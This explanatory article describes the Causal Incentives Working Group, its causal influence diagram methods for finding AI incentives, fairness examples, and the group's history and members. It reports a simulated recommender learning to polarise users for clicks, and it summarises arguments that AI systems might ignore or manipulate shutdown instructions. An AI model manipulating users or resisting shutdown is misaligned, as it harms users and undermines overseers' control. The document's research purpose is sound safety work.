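# The Causal Incentives Working Group: incentive analysis and agent discovery at DeepMind and its partner universities

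## Causal models of decisions

The Causal Incentives Working Group is a small collaboration of researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. It set out to help people design safe and fair AI systems by using causal models, which are mathematical descriptions of what affects what, to understand the systems' incentives. Much of its work starts from the practical question of whether a designer can tell from a system's design, before training it, what the system will try to influence.

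For example, a content recommender picks a series of posts for a user, and training rewards it for clicks. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but posts can also change what the user thinks. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes the worry that, because people with more extreme views are easier to predict, a recommender could earn more clicks by nudging its users towards such views.

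There is some evidence that learning algorithms can find this strategy. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) modelled a media recommender and tested the idea in simulation, using Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Nobody programmed the system to manipulate users, but according to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, it learned to polarise them with its early recommendations and then succeeded more consistently with later ones that catered to the polarisation. The simulated users had only the psychology that their programmers gave them, so the result is little evidence of how often real recommenders do the same to real people.

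The designers would not have seen the problem from records of past clicks alone. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues point out in *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* that influence is a causal concept, and the designers' question is what would happen if the posts were different.

### Structural causal models

The paper that sets out the group's basic framework, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), *Agent Incentives*, reduces the recommender to three variables: the posts shown (D), the user's opinion after seeing them (O) and the clicks (U). A structural causal model (SCM) computes each variable from its direct causes and a random noise term:

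$$D = \pi(\varepsilon_D), \qquad O = f_O(D, \varepsilon_O), \qquad U = f_U(D, O, \varepsilon_U)$$

The noise terms stand for whatever the model leaves out, such as the user's mood that day. They are independent of one another, and no variable may depend on itself through a loop. All the randomness comes from the noise terms, so once they have values, the functions determine everything else.

An intervention sets a variable, or replaces its function, from outside the model. The intervention do(D = d) forces the posts to be d by replacing the function π with the constant d and leaving the other functions unchanged. The symbol $O_d$ stands for the opinion the user would have under that intervention.

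Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Suppose the recommender chooses posts based partly on the user's existing opinions. Political posts in the feed are then evidence that the user was already political. If an experimenter puts political posts into the feed by hand, they are not evidence of this, because the intervention cuts the link from the user's existing opinions to the posts.

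Counterfactuals concern how a particular case that has already happened would have gone if something had been different. For example, suppose a user saw a political post and had a polarised opinion afterwards, and one wants to know whether the same user would have been polarised after an apolitical post. One first uses what happened to update the probabilities of the noise terms, then intervenes to make the post apolitical, and then recomputes the opinion. The user counts as the same because the noise carries over from the actual case to the imagined one.

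Counterfactuals depend on an SCM's functions in a way that interventions do not. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, a doctoral thesis from the group, uses a lawn sprinkler to show that two SCMs can give the same predictions for every intervention but different answers to counterfactual questions. The same can happen with the recommender, as an example with invented numbers shows. In one model, 90% of users become polarised exactly when they see a political post, and the other 10% are contrarians who do the reverse. In a rival model, 80% follow the post, 10% end up polarised whatever they see, and 10% never do. Both models predict that 90% of users will be polarised if everyone is shown political posts, and 10% if everyone is shown apolitical ones. But they differ about a user who saw a political post by chance and became polarised. In the first model, this user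 would not have been polarised by an apolitical post. In the rival model, there is a one-in-nine chance that the user would have ended up polarised anyway. No experiment on posts and opinions can distinguish the two models. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues accordingly write in *Causality: A Brief Introduction* that the main drawback of SCMs is their need for deterministic relationships that are often hard to establish in practice.

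The group's analysis of influence also needs nested counterfactuals, in which the value a variable would take in one hypothetical case becomes an intervention in another. In the recommender example, $O_d$ is the opinion the user would have held after seeing some post d instead of the usual one. $U_{O_d}$ represents the clicks that would result if a user with that opinion saw the usual post, so d can affect it only through the user's opinion. If $U_{O_d}$ differs from U, changing the opinion changes the clicks. The group uses this comparison to define an instrumental control incentive, which is present on a variable when the decision affects utility through that variable under every optimal policy.

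$U_{O_d}$ combines a user's response to one post with the same user's response to another, as if both were the post that the user actually saw. Carey cites Thomas Richardson and James Robins (2013), who object that estimating such "cross-world" quantities requires assumptions that no experiment could test. Carey grants that the thesis cannot always avoid them. The objection seems to matter most for measuring the quantity from user data, and less for ruling out an influence. If posts have no effect on opinions, or opinions have none on clicks, then $U_{O_d}$ equals U whatever the functions are.

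### Influence diagrams

An SCM specifies the recommender's behaviour as one of its functions, π, but nobody knows π before training. An influence diagram leaves π unspecified. It is a directed graph without cycles in which some nodes are decisions (drawn as rectangles), some are utilities (drawn as diamonds), which represent whatever training rewards, and the rest are ordinary variables.

In Everitt and colleagues' recommender diagram, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. The three ordinary variables are the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after reading the posts. The original opinions affect both the model and the later opinions. The posts affect the later opinions and the clicks, and the later opinions also affect the clicks.

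An arrow into a decision is an information link, meaning that the system observes the variable at the arrow's tail before it decides. The recommender's only information link comes from its model of the user, so it can fit its posts to that model but can't observe the user's opinions directly. A policy is the rule that determines the decision from what the system observes, possibly with some randomness. The diagram together with its functions and noise is called a structural causal influence model. Adding a policy turns it into an ordinary SCM, in which interventions and counterfactuals have their usual meaning. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utility variables.

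Decision analysts used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. The group instead uses them to predict what a trained agent would do. These predictions are only as reliable as the assumption that training will find an optimal or near-optimal policy.

### What makes a diagram causal

In an ordinary influence diagram, a missing arrow between two variables may mean only that one gives no further information about the other, even if it affects the other. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994) illustrates this with a bet on a fair coin. The decision is whether to bet on heads or tails, and the outcome is a win or a loss. If the diagram omits the coin, it needs no arrow from the bet to the outcome, because the chance of winning is one half either way. But the bet still affects the outcome, since switching it on any given toss would turn a win into a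 loss or a loss into a win.

They solved this by requiring that no change in the decisions can change a variable once its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) have fixed values. They called a diagram that meets this condition a causal influence diagram. The condition rules out the version of the coin diagram that lacks the arrow, but it deliberately constrains only what happens downstream of the decisions. Their *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) argues that a causal claim is precise only relative to the decisions available. On their view, whether a person's sex causes breast cancer may depend on whether the imagined change is genetic surgery at conception or an operation at birth.

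The working group applies the same name only to diagrams in which every arrow, upstream of the decision as well as downstream, stands for direct causation. In *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) say that A directly causes B, relative to a set of variables, if an outside intervention on A would change B even with all the other variables held fixed.

An appendix to *Agent Incentives* shows why the weaker condition is not enough by comparing two diagrams of one situation, restated here in terms of the recommender. Suppose the user's opinion always matches the posts, and the clicks always match the opinion. The true diagram is a chain, posts → opinion → clicks. A rival diagram has arrows from posts to opinion and from posts to clicks, but none from opinion to clicks. The three variables agree under any policy the system follows, so both diagrams fit the data.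 The rival also passes the 1994 test, since fixing the posts determines everything else.

The two diagrams nevertheless give different incentives. In the chain, the system gets the click by changing the user's opinion, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the opinion. In the rival diagram, the opinion is a by-product, and the system would gain nothing by controlling it. Only an intervention that holds the opinion fixed while changing the posts could settle which diagram is right. If the clicks don't change, the chain is correct. The appendix gives a similar example with two diagrams that differ in the direction of one arrow upstream of the decision. The data are again identical, and only the diagram with the correct arrow shows that an optimal decision may have to respond to the variable further back.

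So nobody can draw the diagram from logs of a running system alone. Everitt and colleagues concede that someone has to know the causal structure, but add that designers often know a good part of it because they chose what the system observes and what it is rewarded for. The recommender's designers know its information link and its reward in this way, but the arrow from posts to opinions is a claim about people. A designer who leaves that arrow out will get a reassuring answer that isn't justified.

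Choosing the variables is another difficulty. In a discussion beneath *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, a reader objected that a causal model always depends on how some observer divides up the world, citing a cube that looks violet to a person but not to a sprinkler's sensor. A reply agreed that causality is relative to the variables, said that each variable needs a well-defined way of measuring it and of setting it, and added that natural language has the same problem. "User opinion", for example, does not meet this requirement. Decision analysts use a "clarity test", described by Heckerman and Shachter, which a variable passes if a clairvoyant who could see past, present and future could name its value. An opinion passes only after someone defines it as, say, the answer to a particular survey question on a particular date.

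### d-separation

Some of the group's tests for incentives depend on whether one variable can carry information about another, given the information the system already has. Researchers can check this on a graph using a rule called d-separation. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) applies the rule to a system that recommends a calorie intake from fitness tracker readings.

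Physical activity affects the step count, and the tracker estimates walking distance from the step count alone, forming the chain activity → step count → estimated distance. The estimate provides information about activity, but nothing more to someone who already knows the step count, because knowing the middle variable of a chain blocks the path between its ends.

In a fork, such as step count ← activity → fitness, the middle node is a common cause of the other two. A high step count suggests a fit user. If one knows the user's activity, the step count adds no information about fitness along this path, so knowing the middle node blocks a fork too.

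A collider behaves in the opposite way. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm (burglar → alarm ← earthquake). Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, so learning of one doesn't change the probability of the other. But once the alarm has gone off, learning of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Knowing the middle variable opens the path, and so does knowing one of its effects, such as a call from the security company.

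In general, a set Z of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in Z, or a collider whose middle node and all that node's descendants are outside Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, whichever way the arrows point, then Z d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z in every model with that graph. If Z leaves a path open, X and Y are dependent given Z in almost all such models. For the fitness tracker, the step count and the recommendation together d-separate the distance estimate from the user's fitness. The graph alone therefore establishes that a system that sees the step count has no use for the estimate.

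### Origins

Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced influence diagrams in the late 1970s. According to Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, they wanted a language for complex decisions that computers could process and lay clients could follow. Their 1981 manuscript remained a technical report until a journal published it in 2005. It had a mild effect on research into automated reasoning, which Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, attributes to a lack of formal underpinning. Researchers focused instead on Bayesian networks, graphs that encode which variables are independent of each other. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, also developed the theory of interventions and counterfactuals that the group relies on. Decision analysts had meanwhile avoided talking about causes, and Heckerman and Shachter thought this was largely because nobody had given them a precise definition of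 cause.

The statistician Philip Dawid joined the two traditions in 2002. He gave each possible intervention its own decision node, with one arrow into the variable it targets, as *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) explains. When the node is idle, the variable depends on its natural causes. Another setting can impose a value and cut the arrows from those causes. Dawid's 2002 paper also contained a "functional influence diagram", which Everitt and colleagues credit as the origin of their own model. But the group's model has both potential responses and deterministic functions, and Dawid (2014) considers the plain decision-node approach simpler and philosophically more straightforward than approaches that use either. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) maintains that a graph with added intervention nodes is enough to represent causal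 properties. The group goes further because it wants nested counterfactuals.

The group applied these tools to a problem raised in writing about advanced AI. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 suggested that some intermediate goals, such as gathering computing resources or avoiding shutdown, would serve a wide range of final goals. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues used a model of a utility-maximising system to show that it might ignore an instruction to shut down or manipulate whether anyone gives it. A system could do this without hostility if it can pursue its goal better while running. Carey remarks that nobody had formally defined these convergent instrumental goals, and that their relation to an agent's intentions and incentives was unclear. The recommender that shifts its users' opinions to collect clicks is a small instance of the same problem and can be drawn as a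 diagram with five nodes.

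## How the working group formed and who took part

In February 2019, DeepMind released *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, a preprint by Tom Everitt, Pedro Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Shane Legg. It used influence diagrams to work out what an AI system would gain from observing or controlling, and is the source of the fitness tracker example above. Legg is one of DeepMind's founders. Everitt had recently finished a doctorate on AI safety at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, who is known for mathematical models of ideal agents. The preprint's subtitle was "Part I: Single Action Settings", but the Causal Incentives Working Group's website lists no Part II among its papers. Instead, Everitt and Legg joined two DeepMind colleagues, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, to draw existing proposals for safe AI as diagrams, and presented the results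 at a workshop later in 2019.

Ryan Carey, who later founded the group with Everitt, was then at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford institute led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that studied large-scale risks to humanity. In his thesis acknowledgements, Carey remembers discussing Pearl's causal models with Everitt at FHI in 2019, and "how it seemed like they might speak to problems in AI safety". He doesn't give a month, so the conversations may have come before or after the preprint.

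Carey came to the subject indirectly. According to his CV, *Ryan Carey*, he studied medicine in Australia and bioinformatics in London, then worked in 2016 and 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Nate Soares, whose 2015 model of a system ignoring its shutdown instruction was discussed earlier, was a researcher there. In 2018 Carey published a paper on the related problem of whether a system that learns its goals from a person would reliably let that person correct it. After an internship at OpenAI, he joined FHI in November 2018 and led its AI safety team from 2019. In his University of Oxford student profile, also titled *Ryan Carey*, he wrote that he had long been interested in problems such as obedience and the manipulation of users, and had increasingly noticed that causal models could help with them.

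The two were soon working together. In 2019 Carey gave a talk called "The Incentives that Shape Behaviour" at DeepMind's safety seminar and again at a DeepMind workshop in Iceland. He also gave a lecture and tutorial on incentives to doctoral students at Oxford. Carey, Everitt, Legg and Eric Langlois of the University of Toronto then wrote a paper with the same title as the talk. *Agent Incentives*, the 2021 paper with the framework described above, replaced both this paper and the February preprint.

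The collaboration was therefore about a year old before it had a name. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that Carey and Everitt had founded a working group in late 2020, with other researchers from Oxford and Toronto. Carey's CV gives the founding year as 2021. Neither source explains its date. They may have counted from different events, since an informal group has no clear founding date.

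FHI also credited the group with four papers since its formation. One was *Agent Incentives*, and the other three covered how learning systems respond when people override their actions, games among several agents, and systems that tamper with their own rewards. The work on reward tampering was older than the group, as it had circulated as a preprint since 2019. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, summarised the first two years or so for DeepMind's safety blog. The post had six authors, who came from DeepMind, Oxford and Toronto.

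### Meetings, software and teaching

On its website, the group invited anyone working on a related topic to write to Everitt and ask to join the meetings, but it gave no schedule or criteria for joining. Outsiders also gave talks, including a one-hour online talk by the machine-learning researcher Phillip Lippe on 4 October 2022, which he lists as *CI Working Group* (2022). Lippe works on causal representation learning, which tries to extract variables with causal meaning from raw data such as video, and he discussed how it might relate to the analysis of incentives. The topic mattered to the group because its diagrams start from variables that are already defined.

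The website also offered tools for using the method. The main one is PyCID, a Python library for building and analysing causal influence diagrams, including diagrams with several agents. James Fox, a doctoral student at Oxford, was first author of the 2021 paper describing it, and Everitt, Carey and Langlois were among his co-authors. The website also had a package for drawing the diagrams in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most researchers in the field use, and a reading list for newcomers that covered both causality and the risks of advanced AI, presumably because few of them knew both subjects.

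In 2023 the group put more effort into teaching. On 31 July, Carey and colleagues gave a tutorial at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). They had presented earlier versions at another AI conference and at University College London. Everitt introduced causal models, Carey covered fairness, human control and the manipulation of users, and Fox covered how to recognise agents and model several at once. Everitt then discussed how systems cope with conditions that differ from their training, and previewed a theorem that he and Jonathan Richens, a colleague at Google DeepMind, had not yet published.

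The last slides divided the group's research into four tasks: turning a real system into a causal model, inferring from the model how an agent will behave, defining ethical concepts such as harm and deception, and designing better objectives. Several slides in the public version carry the label "CONFIDENTIAL TO DEEPMIND FTES ONLY" (full-time employees). The label is probably left over from a company template, since those slides mostly explain published papers.

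The group's blog sequence, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, covered much of the same material for a wider audience on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers post and discuss their work. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In the opening post, Everitt and colleagues promised to keep jargon to a minimum so that researchers from other backgrounds could follow, and hoped readers would join them in building a formal theory of safe AI. Eight people signed that post as "representing" the group.

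The sequence has five posts: an introduction, then one each on causality, agency, incentives and reward hacking (when a system earns high reward in a way its designers did not want). According to its description, the sequence is also meant to cover generalisation, fairness and corrigibility (a system's readiness to accept correction). None of the five posts is titled after any of these three topics, although the tutorial had a part on each.

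### Who belonged

The tutorial slides include a page showing the group's members, with photographs and affiliations. Everitt showed an updated version of the page in May 2024, when he presented the finished theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) at a machine-learning conference. Both versions list thirteen people, two at Google DeepMind and eleven at universities.

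| Institution | July 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Tom Everitt, Jonathan Richens | Tom Everitt, Jonathan Richens |
| Oxford | Ryan Carey, James Fox, Lewis Hammond, David Hyland, Shreshth Malik | Ryan Carey, James Fox, Lewis Hammond, David Hyland |
| Imperial College London | Matt MacDermott, Francis Rhys Ward | Matt MacDermott, Francis Rhys Ward |
| King's College London | Milad Kazemi | Milad Kazemi |
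| University College London | Reuben Adams | – |
| New York University | Sebastian Benthall | Sebastian Benthall |
| University of Barcelona | Damiano Fornasiere | Damiano Fornasiere |
| Chalmers (Sweden) | – | Alvin Ånestrand |
| Chicago | – | Cristina Garbacea |

By 2024, Malik and Adams had left the list and Ånestrand and Garbacea had joined it, while the other eleven names stayed the same. Langlois, whose work had linked the group to Toronto, was already absent in 2023. The 2024 version also has a fourteenth place, with a question mark and the word "You", so the group was still recruiting.

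These lists are a poor guide to who did the research. As of April 2025, the website listed twenty papers by twenty-six authors, only seven of whom appear on either slide. Zachary Kenton, the first author of *Discovering Agents*, is on neither. Eight of the fifteen people on the slides had no paper on the website, though Benthall, Kazemi and Malik each helped write posts in the blog sequence. Membership probably meant taking part in the meetings, and people could write a paper with the group without attending regularly.

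Everitt's name is on eighteen of the twenty papers, and Carey's is on eight. The two without Everitt are a study of games in which agents forget what they knew, by Fox, MacDermott, Hammond and three others, and a paper on harm by Richens and two co-authors who appear nowhere else on the list. Most of the papers therefore came out of separate projects, each with Everitt and a few other people, and the group gave those people a place to meet.

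### Supervision and money

At least six of the eleven university members in 2023 were doctoral students: Carey, Fox, Hammond, MacDermott, Ward and Fornasiere. Everitt was a supervisor or mentor to some of them, as well as a co-author. Fox's biography at Schmidt Sciences, where he now works, lists Everitt and the Oxford computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Alessandro Abate as his supervisors. Oxford's record of his thesis, *Causality and strategic reasoning* (2024), lists only two supervisors, both with Oxford colleges, so Everitt's role may have been informal. Wooldridge and Abate also co-wrote the group's papers on games and on PyCID.

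Francesco Belardinelli and Francesca Toni, also at Imperial, had a similar role. Belardinelli wrote papers with Everitt and both Imperial students, and Toni joined them for the two papers Ward led. On these projects, a student worked with both a university supervisor and a collaborator at a leading AI company.

Fornasiere came by another route. He says on his personal website, *Damiano Fornasiere*, that he completed MATS under Everitt, Richens and Krakovna. MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. His doctorate at Barcelona was in algebraic logic, which is far removed from AI safety, so the mentoring probably did more than his degree to bring him into the field.

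Carey's formal tie to DeepMind was a research internship from July to October 2022, which began in the month his FHI fellowship ended. By then he had been writing papers with Everitt for more than two years, so the internship resulted from their collaboration. His supervisor at Oxford was the statistician Robin Evans, whom he thanks for the freedom to work on all kinds of projects.

There is no sign of a budget for the group as a whole. The known funding went to individuals. DeepMind employed Everitt and Richens. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for Carey's doctoral studies. Fox had public funding from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, through an Oxford doctoral training centre in autonomous systems.

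The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, and NSERC, Canada's research council for science and engineering, probably also supported some of the early work. The trust supports the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, whose page for Carey includes his paper with Everitt, Legg and Langlois, but this connection doesn't establish that there was a grant. NSERC gives scholarships to doctoral students at universities such as Toronto. It is unclear how much either funder or Open Philanthropy contributed.

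Universities, scholarships and one company paid the group's members, so the group itself had few costs and could meet online and keep a simple website. This funding also meant that a member's time for the work could end when their degree or fellowship ended.

### Where the members went

Oxford closed FHI in April 2024. This probably had little direct effect on the group, because Carey's fellowship had ended almost two years earlier and the remaining Oxford members had places in university departments. Hammond was also an FHI affiliate during his doctorate, according to the University of Oxford's *Lewis Hammond*, but he was based in computer science. Carey submitted his thesis two months after the closure.

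More changed for the members when they finished their degrees. Carey did quantitative research at Optiver, a trading firm, and by July 2026 he was a research manager at MATS, the programme Fornasiere had been through. His MATS staff biography, *Ryan Carey*, describes his research on causal models as past work and lists his current interests as AI safety theory and measuring AI progress.

Three of the others went to LawZero, a non-profit research institute that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. Fornasiere is a senior research scientist there and has worked on the mathematics behind "Scientist AI", Bengio's proposal for a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. The tutorial had mentioned an early version in 2023 as an alternative to building ever more capable agents. MacDermott was a research scientist at LawZero until January 2026, when he joined Coefficient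 Giving, the organisation that paid for Carey's doctorate. According to Coefficient Giving's *Matt MacDermott*, he works on its technical AI safety programme.

Ward worked at LawZero too, and at Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which both study the risks of advanced AI. He now directs research at Arrow, a new AI safety non-profit in London. His MATS biography, *Francis Rhys Ward (Rhys)*, describes a more experimental agenda than the group's, including work on "model organisms", which are AI systems that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour.

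Fox leads the AI Safety Science programme at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. He was previously research director of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared research centre. Hammond is research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) lists him in that post in September 2026. Of these jobs, Hammond's is the closest to the work he did with the group, which was mostly about several agents acting at once.

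Six of the group's best-known university members were still working on AI safety or cooperative AI in 2026, but none of their job descriptions at the time mentioned causal incentives. They could still have been researching the subject in their own time, or in jobs with broad descriptions.

Everitt and Richens continued the same kind of research with new collaborators, and more of it took place inside Google DeepMind. In a forum profile that was online in May 2026, Richens describes himself as a research scientist on the company's alignment team. ML Anthology's publication list for Richens includes two papers that he and Everitt presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. One, written with David Abel, is about whether general agents need models of the world. The other is about the limits of predicting agents from their behaviour, and its first author is Alexis Bellot, whom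 the group had thanked in its opening blog post two years earlier.

It is unclear whether the working group still exists. In April 2025, its website still had an invitation to join its meetings, but the list of papers there stopped in 2024. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) appears to include the group under Google DeepMind and names Everitt and Richens. But the review relies on public information, and a website can stay up after a group stops meeting. There is no public announcement that the group has disbanded, and no public evidence that it met in 2026.

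## Drawing a diagram and reading incentives from it

To check a system for unwanted incentives, an assessor first chooses the variables. They should include what the system observes, what it can affect, what training rewards and anything the assessor is worried about, since nobody can test a variable that isn't in the diagram. The assessor then marks the decisions and utilities, and draws an arrow wherever one variable directly causes another. After deleting the information links that an optimal policy can ignore, the assessor tests each variable for four kinds of incentive by looking for particular paths through the diagram.

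In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues analyse a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions, but doesn't want the model to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. The decision is the predicted grade and the utility is its accuracy. The model observes each applicant's gender and high school. Race affects which high school an applicant attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and their education affects their university grade. Gender affects none of these.

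The diagram therefore contains the chain race → high school → education → grade → accuracy. It also has information links from gender and high school to the predicted grade, and an arrow from the predicted grade to accuracy.

### Value of information

A variable has value of information if observing it before deciding would raise the best attainable expected utility. Let $\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}$ be a model in which the decision D can depend on X, and $\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}$ the same model without that information link. X has value of information if

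$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \text{ in } \mathcal{M}_{X \to D} \;>\; \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \text{ in } \mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}$$

where U is the sum of the utilities. Carey gives the example of a player who earns 1 for correctly guessing a coin toss. The player can expect to earn 1 after seeing the coin and 0.5 otherwise, so seeing it is worth 0.5. The definition doesn't cover variables that the decision affects, because the system can't observe them before it decides.

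The graphical criterion uses d-separation. If there is no link from X to the decision, the assessor first adds one. X has no value of information if the decision and the other observations together d-separate it from every utility that the decision can affect. In that case the assessor can delete the link.

In the grade example, the link from gender to the predicted grade can be removed. One path from gender to accuracy runs through the predicted grade, and conditioning on the predicted grade blocks it. Another runs from gender to the predicted grade, back up to the high school, and then through education and grade to accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it leaves the path open, but the high school is also an input to the model, and conditioning on that blocks the path. The link from the high school to the predicted grade has to stay because the path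 from the high school to accuracy through education and grade is open.

A criterion is sound if it never wrongly rules out an incentive, and complete if it rules out every incentive that the arrows alone can exclude. We can see why this one is sound by taking an optimal policy that uses gender and giving it the same gender for every applicant. Once the school and the prediction are fixed, gender doesn't affect expected accuracy, so the altered policy does as well as the original. Some optimal policy therefore ignores gender.

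Completeness is harder to prove. An open path means that the utility depends on X in almost every model with that diagram, but an observation can be related to the utility without being useful. For example, if a drought would lower a farmer's income by the same amount whatever the farmer plants, a drought forecast wouldn't help the farmer choose a crop. Everitt and colleagues point out that an attempted proof from 1999 overlooked this difference.

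In their own proof, they build a model in which the observation is useful. In the simplest case, X is a coin toss, the variables along the open path copy it, and the utility is 1 if the decision matches it. If the path contains a collider, they use a trick from cryptography. Suppose X and a hidden variable Q are separate coin tosses, and the system observes W, which records whether they differ. The system can't infer anything about Q from W alone, but it can work out Q from X and W together. If the utility is 1 for matching Q, observing X raises the expected utility from 0.5 to 1. Two teams that included the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim independently proved the same result in 2020.

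### Response incentives and fairness

A response incentive is present on a variable X when every optimal policy changes its decision under some change to X. Formally, for every optimal policy there must be an intervention do(X = x) and some setting ε of the noise terms for which

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

The policy stays the same during the intervention. After the assessor deletes the useless links, a response incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path still leads from X to the decision.

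Race has such a path, through the high school, but gender doesn't, because its only link was removed. The model may therefore have a response incentive on race but not on gender, even though it observes gender and never observes race. Race has no value of information, because it adds nothing once the model observes the high school, so an assessor who checked only value of information could miss the problem.

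The proof of soundness reuses the policy that ignores useless observations. If no path from X survives, changing X cannot change that policy's decision. To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which useful information travels from X along the surviving path, so every optimal policy must respond to it.

Response incentives are closely connected to counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair to someone if it would have been the same had a sensitive attribute, such as their race, been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to that attribute. Without a response incentive on gender, a model could still be unfair about it, for example if training left it with a dependence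 on gender that doesn't affect accuracy, but maximizing accuracy doesn't require this.

Removing the high school from the model's inputs ends the response incentive on race, because there is no longer a path from race to the prediction. It also makes the model useless in this simple example, because the only input left is gender, which is unrelated to grades. An optimal model would predict the same grade for everyone. Race now has value of information, because it would help a model without the school as an input. If some other input were correlated with race, the model could start using it as a substitute.

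A response incentive is sometimes desirable. Designers generally want a system to respond to its shutdown button, for example, and they can use the same test to check whether it has an incentive to do so.

Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) considered another kind of unfairness in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*. Labels are the true outcomes that a model learns to predict. According to Carey, the paper calls unfairness "introduced" when the predictions differ more between groups than the labels do, and gives graphical conditions under which a model has an incentive to introduce it.

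An invented example shows how this can happen. Two groups of applicants are equally large, and half of each would pass a course. A qualifying test predicts the course result perfectly in group A. Everyone in group B fails the test because it is in a language they don't speak. A model that uses only the test result and minimises squared error will give anyone who passed the test a 100% chance of passing the course. It will give everyone else a one in three chance, because a third of them would pass the course. The average prediction is two in three for group A and one in three for group B, although the groups would do equally well on the course.

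Including each applicant's group among the model's inputs removes the gap. The model would then predict a 50% chance for everyone in group B, and its average prediction for group A would also be 50%. This works for any model that minimises squared error, because its best prediction is the average outcome among people with the same inputs. If group is one of those inputs, the predictions for each group must average to that group's true rate.

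The informed model still has a response incentive on group, and it gives different predictions to two people from different groups with the same test result. Hiding a sensitive attribute can therefore make the averages less fair, but revealing it can lead the model to treat similar people differently. A university would have to decide which problem matters more before it could use a diagram to choose the model's inputs.

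### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

The other two concepts are about influence. A variable has value of control if being able to set it would raise the best attainable expected utility. More precisely, the system may replace the function that determines X with any other function g of the same inputs, and X has value of control if

$$\max_{\pi,\, g} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g}] \;>\; \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U].$$

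This is possible if and only if a directed path leads from X to a utility after the assessor deletes the useless information links.

The path can go through the decision, as in an example by Everitt, Fox and colleagues in the group's blog sequence. Mr Jones reads the weather forecast before deciding whether to water his lawn. Controlling the weather would be valuable to him because rain affects the grass. Controlling the forecast would also be valuable, because he could make it more accurate and water at better times. He would gain nothing from controlling whether his newspaper arrives, since he has no reason to consider that when deciding whether to water.

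Mr Jones can't control the weather, though. The group's first paper, the 2019 preprint, defined incentives by value of information and value of control. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) argued that this definition overstates what drives an agent's behaviour. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so. They introduced response incentives and what the group now calls instrumental control incentives to describe what an agent can respond to or influence.

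Formally, an instrumental control incentive is present on X if, for each optimal policy, there is some situation $\mathrm{pa}_D$ that the system could observe, and some alternative decision d, for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D].$$

The left-hand side uses a nested counterfactual, in which d affects utility only through X. Everitt and colleagues suggest imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that has all the other effects. There is an incentive on X if the first copy affects utility.

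The criterion requires a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. It is sound because, as with posts and opinions earlier, the two sides of the formula are equal if either half of the path is missing. To show that it is complete, Everitt and colleagues take any diagram with such a path and let each variable on the path copy the one before it. The utility then equals the decision, which can be 0 or 1. The best decision is 1, but giving X the value it would have had under a decision of 0 reduces the utility to 0.

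### A worked recommender

The recommender from the start of the subject makes the definition more concrete. Suppose it shows a user either a political or an apolitical post, and that only political posts polarise. The chance of a click is

$$P(\text{click}) = 0.4 + 0.3\,[\text{opinion is polarised}] + 0.1\,[\text{post is apolitical}]$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The numbers are invented.

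| Post | User's opinion | Chance of a click | Can the recommender bring this about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Polarised | 0.7 | Yes |
| Apolitical | Not polarised | 0.5 | Yes |
| Political | Not polarised | 0.4 | No |
| Apolitical | Polarised | 0.8 | No |

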